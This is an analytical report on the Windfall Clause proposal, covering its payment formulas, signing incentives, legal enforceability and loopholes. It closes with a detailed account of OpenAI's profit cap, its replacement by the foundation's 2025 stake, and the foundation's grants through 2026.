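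A firm therefore has good reason to sign early or not at all. O'Keefe and colleagues draw the same conclusion and describe their project as time-sensitive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which models AI development as a contest between firms, adds that the clause becomes relevant to a firm's decisions only once the firm believes it could plausibly develop transformative AI. But by then the firm may no longer be willing to sign.

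Companies now above the 0.1% line have already lost part of the discount for signing early. The report's estimate assumes that a firm pays nothing unless it earns windfall profits, but Alphabet would start paying at once. If it owed $420 million every year, that obligation alone would be valued at about $4.2 billion under the report's method, before adding anything for the chance of a true windfall. A smaller developer that makes no profit could still sign at almost no cost.

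If managers follow their shareholders' interests, early signing also tends to attract firms that do not expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a firm should be less willing to sign as its chance of an imminent windfall rises. They suggest that a firm with better prospects could promise a smaller share to keep its expected cost about the same. On the report's numbers, a firm with a 10% chance of success in 2060 could match the original expected cost of $649 million by promising about $49 billion a year instead of $488 billion. That might persuade it to sign, but the world would receive the least from the firms most likely to succeed.

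Investors may pay less attention to the cost than the calculation implies. Ramiro, a commenter in *FHI Report*, asked accountants how a company would record the promise. They thought it would probably count as a remote contingent liability, which international accounting rules don't require a company to include in its accounts. He also suspected that investors care even less about the distant future than a 10% discount rate suggests. A start-up's managers could then sign without lowering its value, though the obligation would be harder to ignore as profits grew.

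O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise can cost the firm very little and still be worth a great deal to everyone else, because the two sides should discount the future differently. A shareholder can reasonably treat a payment in 2060 as almost worthless today, but extreme concentration of wealth would be about as bad in 2060 as it would be now. They also hope that the promise would calm fears about AI even if no firm ever paid. That benefit depends on people believing in a payment that the firm itself considers very unlikely.

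### Split markets and reinvested revenue

Under the illustrative function, the total owed depends heavily on how many firms share the profits. Suppose five developers each earn 0.9% of GWP. Each owes 1% of its profits above the threshold of 0.1% of GWP. That comes to 0.008% of GWP per firm, or 0.04% for all five. A single firm earning the same combined profit, 4.5% of GWP, would owe 0.009% of GWP on its profits up to 1% of GWP, plus 20% of the remaining 3.5%, for a total of 0.709%. With GWP at $117 trillion, the five firms would pay about $47 billion and the single firm about $830 billion.

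This makes some sense if the aim is to prevent one company from becoming too rich and powerful, since five competitors are less dangerous than a monopoly. But O'Keefe and colleagues also want to compensate people who lose their jobs, and those people are no better off if five companies replaced them than if one did. Competition might lower prices and help them as customers, but the example already assumes that the five firms have kept 4.5% of GWP as profit.

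Lower thresholds would raise more from the five firms, but they would also charge profitable companies that have nothing to do with AI breakthroughs. Alternatively, the clause could apply the brackets to the combined profits of all signatories and divide the total payment among them. Each firm's payment would then depend on how well its rivals did. A firm with profits of 0.9% of GWP would owe almost 18 times as much if four equally successful competitors had also signed, so it would have a strong reason to hope they didn't.

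The function's other weakness is that it counts only profit, and a growing AI developer may not have any. A company that earns $1 trillion in revenue and spends all of it on computing power, salaries and research owes nothing, even if its systems have replaced millions of workers. OpenAI has planned for years without profit. In September 2025, The Information reported that the company expected to use up about $115 billion in cash through 2029.

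A forecast of cash spending can differ from a forecast of losses because of how accounts treat the cost of computing power. If a developer rents computing power, the whole cost reduces that year's profit. If it builds its own data centre, it spends the cash at once, but its accounts spread the cost over the years it uses the building and chips. Two developers with the same revenue and computing power could therefore owe different amounts in a given year. Either way, a company that spends as fast as OpenAI planned to would stay well below $117 billion in annual profit.

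Some of this money would still be shared under the clause, but later or through another company. If the spending pays off, the developer will eventually earn profits and owe a share of them. Meanwhile, much of what it spends on chips becomes profit for firms such as Nvidia, which would pay if they had signed. But O'Keefe and colleagues define the relevant firms as those that build or use AI systems capable of earning windfall profits. A campaign that signed up only developers could miss the suppliers making most of the money.

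The yearly calculation can also be too harsh. A developer that lost 1% of GWP in one year and earned 2% in the next would have a net profit of 1% over the two years. Under the illustrative function, it would owe 0.209% of GWP for the good year, with no reduction for the earlier loss. Most tax systems let a company subtract some earlier losses from later profits. A windfall function could do the same, but this would delay the first payment.

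### Other triggers and other ways to pay

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he increasingly favoured a trigger based on a firm's market value, the total price of its shares. A firm can reduce its profits by spending more or moving money around, but it has little reason to lower its share price, and its shareholders would object if it tried. A market-value trigger would also apply to a developer that reinvests all its revenue, as long as investors expect the spending to pay off.

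The brackets would need new numbers, however, because market value reflects many years of expected profit. A firm that earns 0.1% of GWP a year and trades at 20 times its profits is worth 2% of GWP. If the existing brackets applied to that value, it would owe 0.209% of GWP, more than twice its annual profit. A firm with no profits would have to borrow or sell shares to pay, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. Share prices also swing widely, so a firm might pay a large sum at the top of a boom based on expected profits that never come. A private developer has no daily share price, so the contract would need a method for valuing it.

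A firm could also pay by issuing new shares to a non-profit, which would then receive part of all future dividends. Every existing shareholder would own a slightly smaller part of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped this would keep investors from preferring firms that had not signed, because the company could sell new investors a special class of shares with a prior claim on windfall profits.

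The former analyst in *FHI Report* doubted that owing shares instead of cash would help much. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of shares, and a company that owes shares can cancel the effect by buying back the same amount from other investors. The cost to its owners is the same. A prior claim on the company's assets does not help much either, since it matters mainly in a bankruptcy, and a bankrupt firm would owe nothing under the clause.

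He thought the clause would protect new investors if it applied only to the shares that exist when the firm signs. If a company with 80 shares signs and then sells 10 more, the highest rate on its profits falls from 50% to 44.4%, because the new shares are exempt. But this would make the clause easy to escape. Three founders could sign, sell most of their company to investors over the following years, and pay themselves in new shares. By the time the company was large, the clause might cover only 1% of its shares, and the company could buy those back.

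O'Keefe later wrote in the same discussion that the best option was probably to issue "super-junior" shares at the time of signing and hold them in trust. Such shares rank behind all the others, so they are worth very little until the company becomes enormously profitable. New investors would know about them and could offer a lower price to account for them. A rival without such shares would still be worth somewhat more to investors, because it would not have given away part of its largest potential profits. But the non-profit would own something from the first day, without waiting for a future board to hand it over.

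Convertible bonds would work similarly. The firm would give a non-profit bonds that turn into shares only if the firm earned windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using non-voting shares, partly to avoid the legal complications of handing over control of the company. After the conversion, the non-profit would receive dividends whenever the firm paid them, even in years when the firm's profits fell back below 1% of GWP.

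Converting all the bonds at once would bring back the problem that the brackets were designed to avoid. If they all converted when profits reached 1% of GWP, a firm just below that level could lose a large part of its value by earning one more dollar, so it would have a strong reason to spend the dollar instead. Several smaller sets of bonds, each with a higher trigger than the last, would make the loss at each conversion smaller. A developer that reinvested everything could still put off conversion for years, unless the trigger was its market value rather than its profits.

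## Whether a promise of future profits can be enforced

Payments under a Windfall Clause might fall due decades after the people who signed it have left the firm. Whether the clause would still be enforceable depends partly on company law, which determines what directors may promise, and partly on contract law, which determines what happens if the firm breaks the promise. The company law that applies is normally that of the place where the firm is incorporated, which for many large American corporations is Delaware. The parties can choose which contract law applies, and many choose English law for international agreements, even if they have no base in England.

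### Whether directors may sign

Directors must act in their company's interests, but Delaware courts let them make most decisions about giving away its profits under the *business judgment rule*. If the directors inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake, a judge will not ask whether their decision was wise. A donation can pass this test even if the company gains only goodwill.

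Delaware courts also expect a gift to be reasonable in size. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, shareholders of Occidental Petroleum challenged the company's plan to fund a museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or 15% to 17%. The court did not settle the figure but found the gift "within the range of reasonableness", and Delaware's supreme court upheld the decision. The case is a fairly weak precedent because the judge approved a settlement without holding a full trial.

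In the 2060 example, the firm pays $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits, just under the 10% guide. Under the illustrative function, the payment exceeds 10% of profits once profits pass about 1.9% of GWP, and reaches 18% when profits are 10% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that exceeding 10% does not matter, because a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm signs, which is low while a windfall seems unlikely and distant.

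They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted a large block of options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay at a company of Facebook's size in 2005, but the options were probably reasonable when granted. The comparison supports judging the clause's cost as of when the firm signs it. But Zuckerberg worked for his options, while the body distributing the windfall offers the firm little beyond goodwill.

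The argument also weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. The 10% guide would allow a gift of about $16 billion on Alphabet's 2025 profits, which is less than the $17 billion that signing would cost a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall in ten years. Directors who thought a windfall was close would have to point to very large benefits from signing. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom, because Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

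English judges are even less likely to interfere. In 2022 John Bridge, then a law student, began *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, which tests the clause against the law of seven jurisdictions, including England, India and Singapore. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, he concludes that directors need only honestly believe that the deal will promote the company's success. A court would overrule them only if no reasonable director could have agreed to it.

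A shareholder might wait until the firm was rich and then ask a court to block the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a claim would come too late in Delaware, where they normally expire three years after the firm signs. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, the court rejected shareholders' argument that every payment under an old contract was a new wrong. Delaware judges also hesitate to cancel the rights of an outsider who did nothing improper. In 2012 a judge refused to rewrite the energy company El Paso's merger agreement with Kinder Morgan, although he thought El Paso's shareholders would probably win their case. A distributor could expect similar protection unless it had helped the directors breach their duties.

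### Who could sue

Courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The distributor could meet this requirement by agreeing to set up charitable programmes or to publicise the firm's donations. American courts are also more willing to enforce promises to charity. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, a promise to donate is binding even without proof that the charity relied on it. California and New York require the charity to have acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would be enough. In England, the firm could sign a deed, a formal document that needs no consideration, or the distributor could pay the firm a small sum as consideration.

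The contract must also give somebody a good reason to sue. If a firm owed $488 billion a year to ten billion people, a default would cost each person about $50, and few would hire a lawyer over that. They could join a class action, but organising one across every country would be extremely difficult. If the firm instead owed the money to a single distributor, that distributor would lose the whole sum and have reason to spend heavily on recovering it.

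The distributor's managers would then also need supervision, since they could misuse the money or settle a strong case for too little. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its funds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor's charter should give an outside body the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

Competition law could void an otherwise valid contract. British law prohibits arrangements between companies that distort trade, and the regulator can treat a company's public announcements as such an arrangement if they reduce rivals' uncertainty about what it will do. Bridge thinks the regulator is unlikely to object to the clause, but if it did, the contracts would be void and the firms could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. He advises signatories not to promote the clause loudly or urge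 competitors to join. That advice would be awkward to follow, because good publicity is supposed to be one of the reasons firms sign.

### Ways out of the contract

A firm might move its profits to a company that has not signed the clause. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would have the clause bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Companies were able to avoid American tax by leaving profits abroad because the tax rules treated foreign profits differently, but a contract need not do so. The drafters would still have to deal with companies in which the signatory holds only a minority stake, and with any new parent company that the signatory's owners create.

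Paying the profits to shareholders before the distributor can claim them is a less promising way to avoid the clause. The windfall function counts profits before the firm pays any dividends, so a dividend does not reduce what the firm owes. Delaware companies must also allow for their liabilities when calculating how much they can pay shareholders. This protection depends on the clause being legally binding, because if it were only a pledge, the firm could pay out all its money and owe the distributor nothing.

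The firm could also sell its AI systems to a company not bound by the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. If the systems are worth $9 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds, shareholders keep $3 trillion. Selling the systems for $6 trillion would leave them only $2 trillion, so they should refuse any offer below $9 trillion.

That reasoning assumes the shareholders have no interest in the buyer. Bridge describes a controlling shareholder who privately believes that one part of the business has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder arranges for the company to sell that part to another company in return for shares in the buyer, which the seller then passes on to its own shareholders. If outsiders do not yet see how valuable the technology is, the recorded price may be far too low to trigger a large payment. The seller's shareholders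 then collect any windfall through their shares in the buyer.

An English court could disregard a sham company that the firm had set up to avoid its obligations. It can also undo a sale at a very low price if the seller meant to keep assets from its creditors. But the distributor would have to prove that the technology was worth far more than the buyer paid, even though the technology had not yet earned any profits. The court would also protect a buyer who had acted honestly. And a developer's value lies partly in its staff, who did not sign the clause and could leave to start another company. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor.

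A general duty to act in good faith might cover tricks the drafters did not foresee. American law reads such a duty into every contract, although Delaware judges use it sparingly. English judges have traditionally disliked these duties and interpreted them narrowly. Bridge therefore recommends that an English contract begin by stating its purpose and then prohibit particular acts. The firm might, for example, have to warn the distributor before transferring any AI technology in exchange for shares. The distributor could then ask a court to stop the transfer, which is much easier than reversing it.

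### Spending trillions to avoid paying

A list of prohibitions may never be long enough if the firm can afford to keep searching for gaps. O'Keefe, posting as Cullen (2022), published a similar objection in *Jan Leike*, which Leike, an AI safety researcher, had written in 2020. Leike imagines a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. The clause's drafters must work long before the windfall, on a tiny budget. If they spent $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

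Leike admits that he made up the numbers, and they overstate what a firm would owe under the illustrative function. With gross world product at $117 trillion, a firm that made $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion, which is still 200,000 times his drafting budget.

Leike looks for a past lawsuit that was nearly as unequal. When American states sued the tobacco industry, the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, but the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two activists over a leaflet. The activists spent about £30,000 over ten years, while the company reportedly spent several million pounds or dollars, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The activists lost, although the judge accepted some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the trial had been unfair. Leike concludes that nobody knows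 whether a legal system could withstand a far greater imbalance.

He compares the cost of drafting with the cost of litigation, but the distributor could also spend money once the dispute began. Richard Ngo pointed out that the beneficiaries would have as much at stake as the firm, though they would need to raise the funds to litigate. Paolo Bova, a commenter, suggested that rich governments might help them, but was unsure whether those governments would make it a priority. Brad West, another commenter, argued that once a firm has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending another billion dollars adds little, and the outcome depends mostly on the facts and the judge.

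West's reply is persuasive about arguments in court but less so about lobbying, because a firm can spend money to change the law that the court applies. The firm could also reward people who help it hide profits or move technology. Leike's objection is therefore strongest when it includes everything a firm might buy, including political influence.

Cullen O'Keefe was not convinced by the objection, partly because the contract could make the firm pay the distributor's legal costs. He also suggested borrowing standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and where the firm may be based. He preferred to turn the right to payment into a financial security. Investors who bought part of it would have the money and the motive to enforce payment, though they would also take part of any windfall.

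### What a court would award

The simplest breach would be a refusal to pay after the accounts showed a windfall. Because the formula would give a definite sum, the distributor could sue for it as a debt without having to prove any other loss.

Bridge argues that refusing to pay might still be the cheaper choice. A firm that breaks its promise might lose in court and pay the full amount plus legal fees, but it might also win and pay nothing. If a firm owed $488 billion and had a 90% chance of losing, refusing to pay would cost it $439 billion on average before legal fees, $49 billion less than keeping its promise.

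The same reasoning would imply that firms should default on ordinary debts whenever they have some chance of winning in court. Firms usually pay because default brings interest charges, seized assets and lenders who no longer trust them. Bridge acknowledges that his calculation leaves out damage to the firm's reputation and the possibility that its managers want to keep the promise.

His argument is stronger for breaches before the windfall, such as a secret sale of the technology. Damages in English law are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When a loss depends on an uncertain future, the judge estimates the chances, but awards nothing for a merely speculative prospect. A judge who doubted that an AI company could soon earn 1% of the world's income might therefore award very little.

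Delay could help the distributor, because a court may consider events after the breach when it assesses damages. In *The Golden Victory*, a 2007 shipping case, the House of Lords reduced the damages because a war had since broken out. A distributor whose case came to trial after the windfall could similarly point to profits that the buyer had already made.

To satisfy their shareholders, the firm's directors would have said when they signed that a windfall was very unlikely and that the promise cost almost nothing. If the firm later sold the technology, its lawyers could also quote those statements as evidence that the distributor had lost almost nothing. Bridge suggests a term in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect. But the more strongly this term is worded, the harder it becomes for the directors to defend the promise as cheap.

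Bridge thought an English court would probably strike out his suggested term as a penalty, because it could lead to enormous damages. Under the leading case, *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), a term is a penalty if it punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. In that case, the UK Supreme Court upheld a term that cost a businessman tens of millions of dollars for competing with a company after selling his stake in it. Judges also assume that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power can usually decide for themselves what is reasonable.

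The test makes Bridge's worry seem overstated. It applies only to what a party must do after breaking a contract, so the windfall payment could not be a penalty, however large. An agreement that a windfall is realistic also sets no sum, so the judge would still have to estimate the loss. A term that demanded $500 billion for any early breach would be much more vulnerable to challenge as a penalty.

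In Delaware, a court will enforce damages fixed in advance if the loss was hard to predict at signing and the amount was reasonable. On the figures O'Keefe and colleagues use, the distributor's rights were worth $649 million at signing, so $500 billion would be hard to justify. The drafters could avoid this problem by tying the payment to later events. For example, the contract might let the firm sell its AI technology if it pays a share of what the buyer earns from it. That payment would then be part of the original bargain.

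Delaware courts have recently been willing to enforce harsh terms that experienced parties accept. Seitz (2024), the state's chief justice, restated a ruling that let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold money from departing partners who went on to compete with it. The court did not ask whether the term was reasonable. But a partner losing a future benefit is different from a firm having to pay damages, so the ruling offers the distributor only limited support.

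A court might also not let the distributor claim for losses suffered by the people it meant to help. In *Crispo v. Musk* (2023), which arose from Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, the agreement said that if Musk wrongly abandoned the deal, Twitter could claim the extra money its shareholders had stood to receive. The judge reasoned that Twitter could not recover a gain that would never have belonged to it. Delaware changed this rule in 2024, but only for mergers. A Windfall Clause should therefore state that the money is owed to the distributor itself.

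A court can sometimes order a party to do what it promised, which is called *specific performance*. English and Delaware courts generally reserve this remedy for cases where money would be inadequate, so it is better suited to a promise to issue shares or disclose accounts than to a promise of cash. English courts will not order it for a pure gift, even one promised by deed, which is a reason for the distributor to give something in return. If the parties agree to the remedy in their contract, Delaware judges give that term weight, but English judges still decide for themselves whether to order it. When Musk tried to abandon the $44 billion Twitter deal in 2022, the company asked a Delaware court to make him complete it, and he did so before the trial.

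### Shares, experts and legal fees

Bridge found no complete solution and recommended that an experienced barrister check his work. Giving the distributor shares from the start appears to be the most useful of the safeguards he and O'Keefe propose. As a shareholder, the distributor could demand certain records, and the directors would also owe it duties. If the firm sold its technology for another company's shares and passed those shares on to its own shareholders, the distributor could receive some of them.

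The terms of the shares would need careful drafting, because other shareholders could reduce the distributor's portion by issuing more shares, and shares that rank behind all others might receive nothing when the firm passed on the proceeds of a sale. Setting up the arrangement could also be hard for a company with many investors, since under the default rules in England, creating a new class of shares requires 75% of shareholders' votes. Google DeepMind could meet that requirement easily because it has a single owner.

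Both sides could agree to let a panel of experts decide how much the distributor had lost, since courts rarely overturn such decisions. This would help if judges were reluctant to believe in a windfall. But the firm would want sceptics on the panel, and people who understood AI when the firm signed might not understand it twenty years later. The firm would also know more than the panel about its own technology.

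Making the firm pay legal fees would matter more in the United States, where each side normally pays its own, than in England, where the loser usually pays much of the winner's bill. Payment after the verdict would not help a distributor that ran out of money before then. To help such a distributor, the firm would have to pay the costs as they arose or put money aside when it signed. Neither would protect the distributor from a firm that ignored the verdict.

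### When the courts cannot help

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars a year would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a record of enforcing their judgments, and giving the distributor access to any AI system that would help the firm in litigation. They do not claim that these measures would be enough. Bridge planned to examine a breakdown in the rule of law later in his series, but he shelved the project in 2023.

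Even without such a breakdown, the firm's own government could stop the payments by taxing the windfall first or nationalising the company. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suitable tax should replace the firm's obligation, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. They would accept a well-designed global tax but not a poorly designed national one. If the independent body were not strict, a firm could lobby for a small tax at home and then claim it no longer owed anything abroad.

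A government could also forbid the payment. American law already lets a president who declares a national emergency block many payments to foreign recipients. If paying became illegal in the firm's home country, courts in Delaware and England would probably excuse the firm while the ban lasted. A court elsewhere might still rule for the distributor, but it could seize only the firm's assets in its jurisdiction. The ban would still cover the distributor's shares in a Delaware company if the distributor moved abroad, because Delaware law treats those shares as located in Delaware.

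The firm might welcome such a ban. Bridge imagines British politicians pressing the competition regulator to void the clause so that the state could tax or nationalise the firm, while the firm accepts a fine in return for permanent release. Money the distributor had already received would be safest, but under the illustrative function it would receive very little until the firm's profits passed 1% of GWP.

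## OpenAI's profit cap and the foundation stake that replaced it

The Windfall Clause remains a proposal, but OpenAI made a comparable promise in 2019 and kept it in force for six years. Its history is the best evidence so far of what happens to such a promise once extreme profits start to look possible.

### A ceiling of a hundred times

OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in 2015 and expected donations to pay for its research. The cost of computing soon exceeded what donors would give. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

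In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore announced what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money. Each investor and employee agreed in advance to a limit on what they could earn, and any returns above it belonged to the nonprofit. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their money. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before the cap applied.

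Few investments ever return a hundredfold, which over 20 years is about 26% a year, and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. But OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, in which case nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors. But the nonprofit had no set date for receiving any money. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research, which would have delayed payouts to both investors and the nonprofit. It also reserved the right to change the arrangement "as the world changes".

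### How the caps changed

OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, as the risk to investors fell. Fortune (2019) reported in July that later investors would have different caps and that Microsoft, which had just agreed to invest, was not part of the first round. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor separately and has not published a full list, so outsiders cannot work out how much investors could have earned in total.

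Some caps may also have been due to rise. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, cites 2023 reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change, according to the post. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 250 times after five years and 620 times after ten. An investor whose holding grew by less than 20% a year would get further from the cap every year. If the reports are right, the promise that OpenAI dropped in 2025 was already much weaker than the one it announced in 2019.

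### What replaced the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could both challenge the plan. After they pressed the company, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

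The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received ordinary shares instead. These made up 26% of the company and were worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own the same kind of stock, with no cap on its returns.

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, cites a report in *The Information* that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's description of the warrant, because the company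 was worth about $500 billion at the time of the deal, so the warrant would only be starting to pay off at $5 trillion.

The attorneys general set conditions before they agreed not to object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also agreed to give 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control. A court in San Francisco would hear any dispute.

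These conditions do much more to protect the foundation's control than its money. The California memorandum relies on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was financially fair to the nonprofit. It sets no minimum for grants, does not stop new share issues from shrinking the foundation's 26% stake, and does not require the foundation to spend anything abroad. The board may even give up the foundation's controlling shares.

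Critics also doubt that the foundation has much real control. When the deal closed, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although the conditions required a second director who did not within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The overlap matters for the money too, because the foundation's directors would have to defend its share against the company.

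### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' case

OpenAI made the change mainly because it needed more capital. It told California's attorney general in a letter that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, and Meta as much as $65 billion. If the company fell behind these rivals, the nonprofit's claim to OpenAI's extreme profits would be worthless.

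In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) gave the further reason that the foundation would now have large resources before the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the cap, the foundation would have had to wait until investors and staff had collected all they were due.

Obsolete quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment does not really limit a company's ability to raise money. Obsolete adds that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors who wanted them removed must have thought this possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the caps made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". But if competition had made extreme profits unlikely, keeping the caps would have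 cost investors little.

Start-up investors have reason to dislike even a high profit cap, because they expect a few huge successes to pay for many failures. Some of OpenAI's investors were also no longer far from the cap. Someone who invested when the company was worth $5 billion would have had a hundredfold gain on paper, before dilution, when it reached $500 billion.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had owned most of the company's potential profits and accepted far less. According to Obsolete, he thinks control alone would have justified a stake of 20% to 40%, before any payment for the lost profits. Whether the nonprofit made a bad trade depends on how much the company eventually earns.

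### When the cap would have paid more

Let *V* be everything the company ever distributes to its owners, and *C* the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was less than *C*. With the stake, it receives 0.26*V*. Ignoring dilution and the warrant, the two are equal when

*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* = *C* / 0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*

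The stake pays the nonprofit more than the cap would have, but only below that level. Once investors had reached their caps, the nonprofit would have received all of each extra dollar, compared with the 26 cents it receives now.

Suppose that *C* was $1 trillion, as it would be if investors had put in $50 billion with an average cap of 20 times:

| Total distributed (*V*) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
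|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The last row uses a value for OpenAI that Obsolete derives from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. At that value, the nonprofit would lose almost $22 trillion by holding the stake. The warrant could make up that loss only if it gave the foundation another 71% of the company.

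The formula slightly understates what the nonprofit would have received under the cap when *V* is low, because the nonprofit also held a capped stake of its own, which it had received in 2019 in exchange for assets. The size of *C* is a more serious uncertainty. If it was $4 trillion, the foundation's stake would pay more than the cap even when *V* was $5 trillion. If all the caps rose by 20% a year, *C* would double about every four years, and so would the break-even point. The claim that the public lost trillions therefore depends on the capped returns being small compared with what OpenAI will eventually be worth.

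With *C* at $1 trillion, however, even a small chance of a windfall makes the cap worth more on average than the stake. If OpenAI distributes either $0.5 trillion or $10 trillion, and the larger sum has a 2% chance, the cap and the stake are each worth about $180 billion on average. At any higher chance, the cap is worth more.

OpenAI could answer that the caps made success less likely by driving investors away. If the chance of the larger sum was 5% with the caps in place, the nonprofit's claim had an expected value of $450 billion. Removing the caps would have to raise that chance to about 13% for the stake to be worth as much. That is a lot to expect from a change in the type of shares, unless the company would have run out of money without it.

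If OpenAI is moderately successful, the foundation does better with the stake, because the cap might never have paid it anything. In a true windfall, the case the cap was designed for, the foundation has given up most of its claim. Its 26% of profits would still be more than a firm would owe under the illustrative Windfall Clause until those profits passed 10% of gross world product.

### The stake in 2026

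The foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since the deal because OpenAI has sold new shares. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The new investors received about 14% of the company, which would reduce a 26% stake to about 22.3%. In November OpenAI raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That would leave the foundation with about 22%.

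A 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion at the November valuation, more than twice what the original 26% was worth. The 22% is a rough estimate, and the true percentage will be lower if OpenAI has also issued new shares to staff. The valuation is also uncertain, as OpenAI had hoped for $1.4 trillion.

The foundation can't yet fund its grants from dividends. Interfax-Ukraine reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To make large grants, the foundation must sell shares or find cash elsewhere, and every share it sells reduces its part of any later windfall. Selling would be easier if the shares traded on a stock exchange. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 but then postponed it, likely until 2027 at the earliest. An offering of new shares would dilute the foundation's stake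 again.

### Where the money has gone

The foundation had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, of which $26.8 billion was rights to shares and the rest was shares it already owned, according to EconoTimes. It granted $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

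Even $1 billion is only 0.6% of those assets. American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here. OpenAI's founders chose a public charity, a type of nonprofit exempt from that rule. Taylor promised an initial $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, but set no deadline.

Very little of the money appears to have left the United States in 2025. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026) reports that about $40.5 million of that year's grants went to 208 American nonprofits. Sina Finance labels the article as AI-generated, so the figure may be unreliable, but if it is right, at most about 1% of the total went abroad. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) shows that the same programme gave $50 million to 163 organisations in 2026, all of them in the United States.

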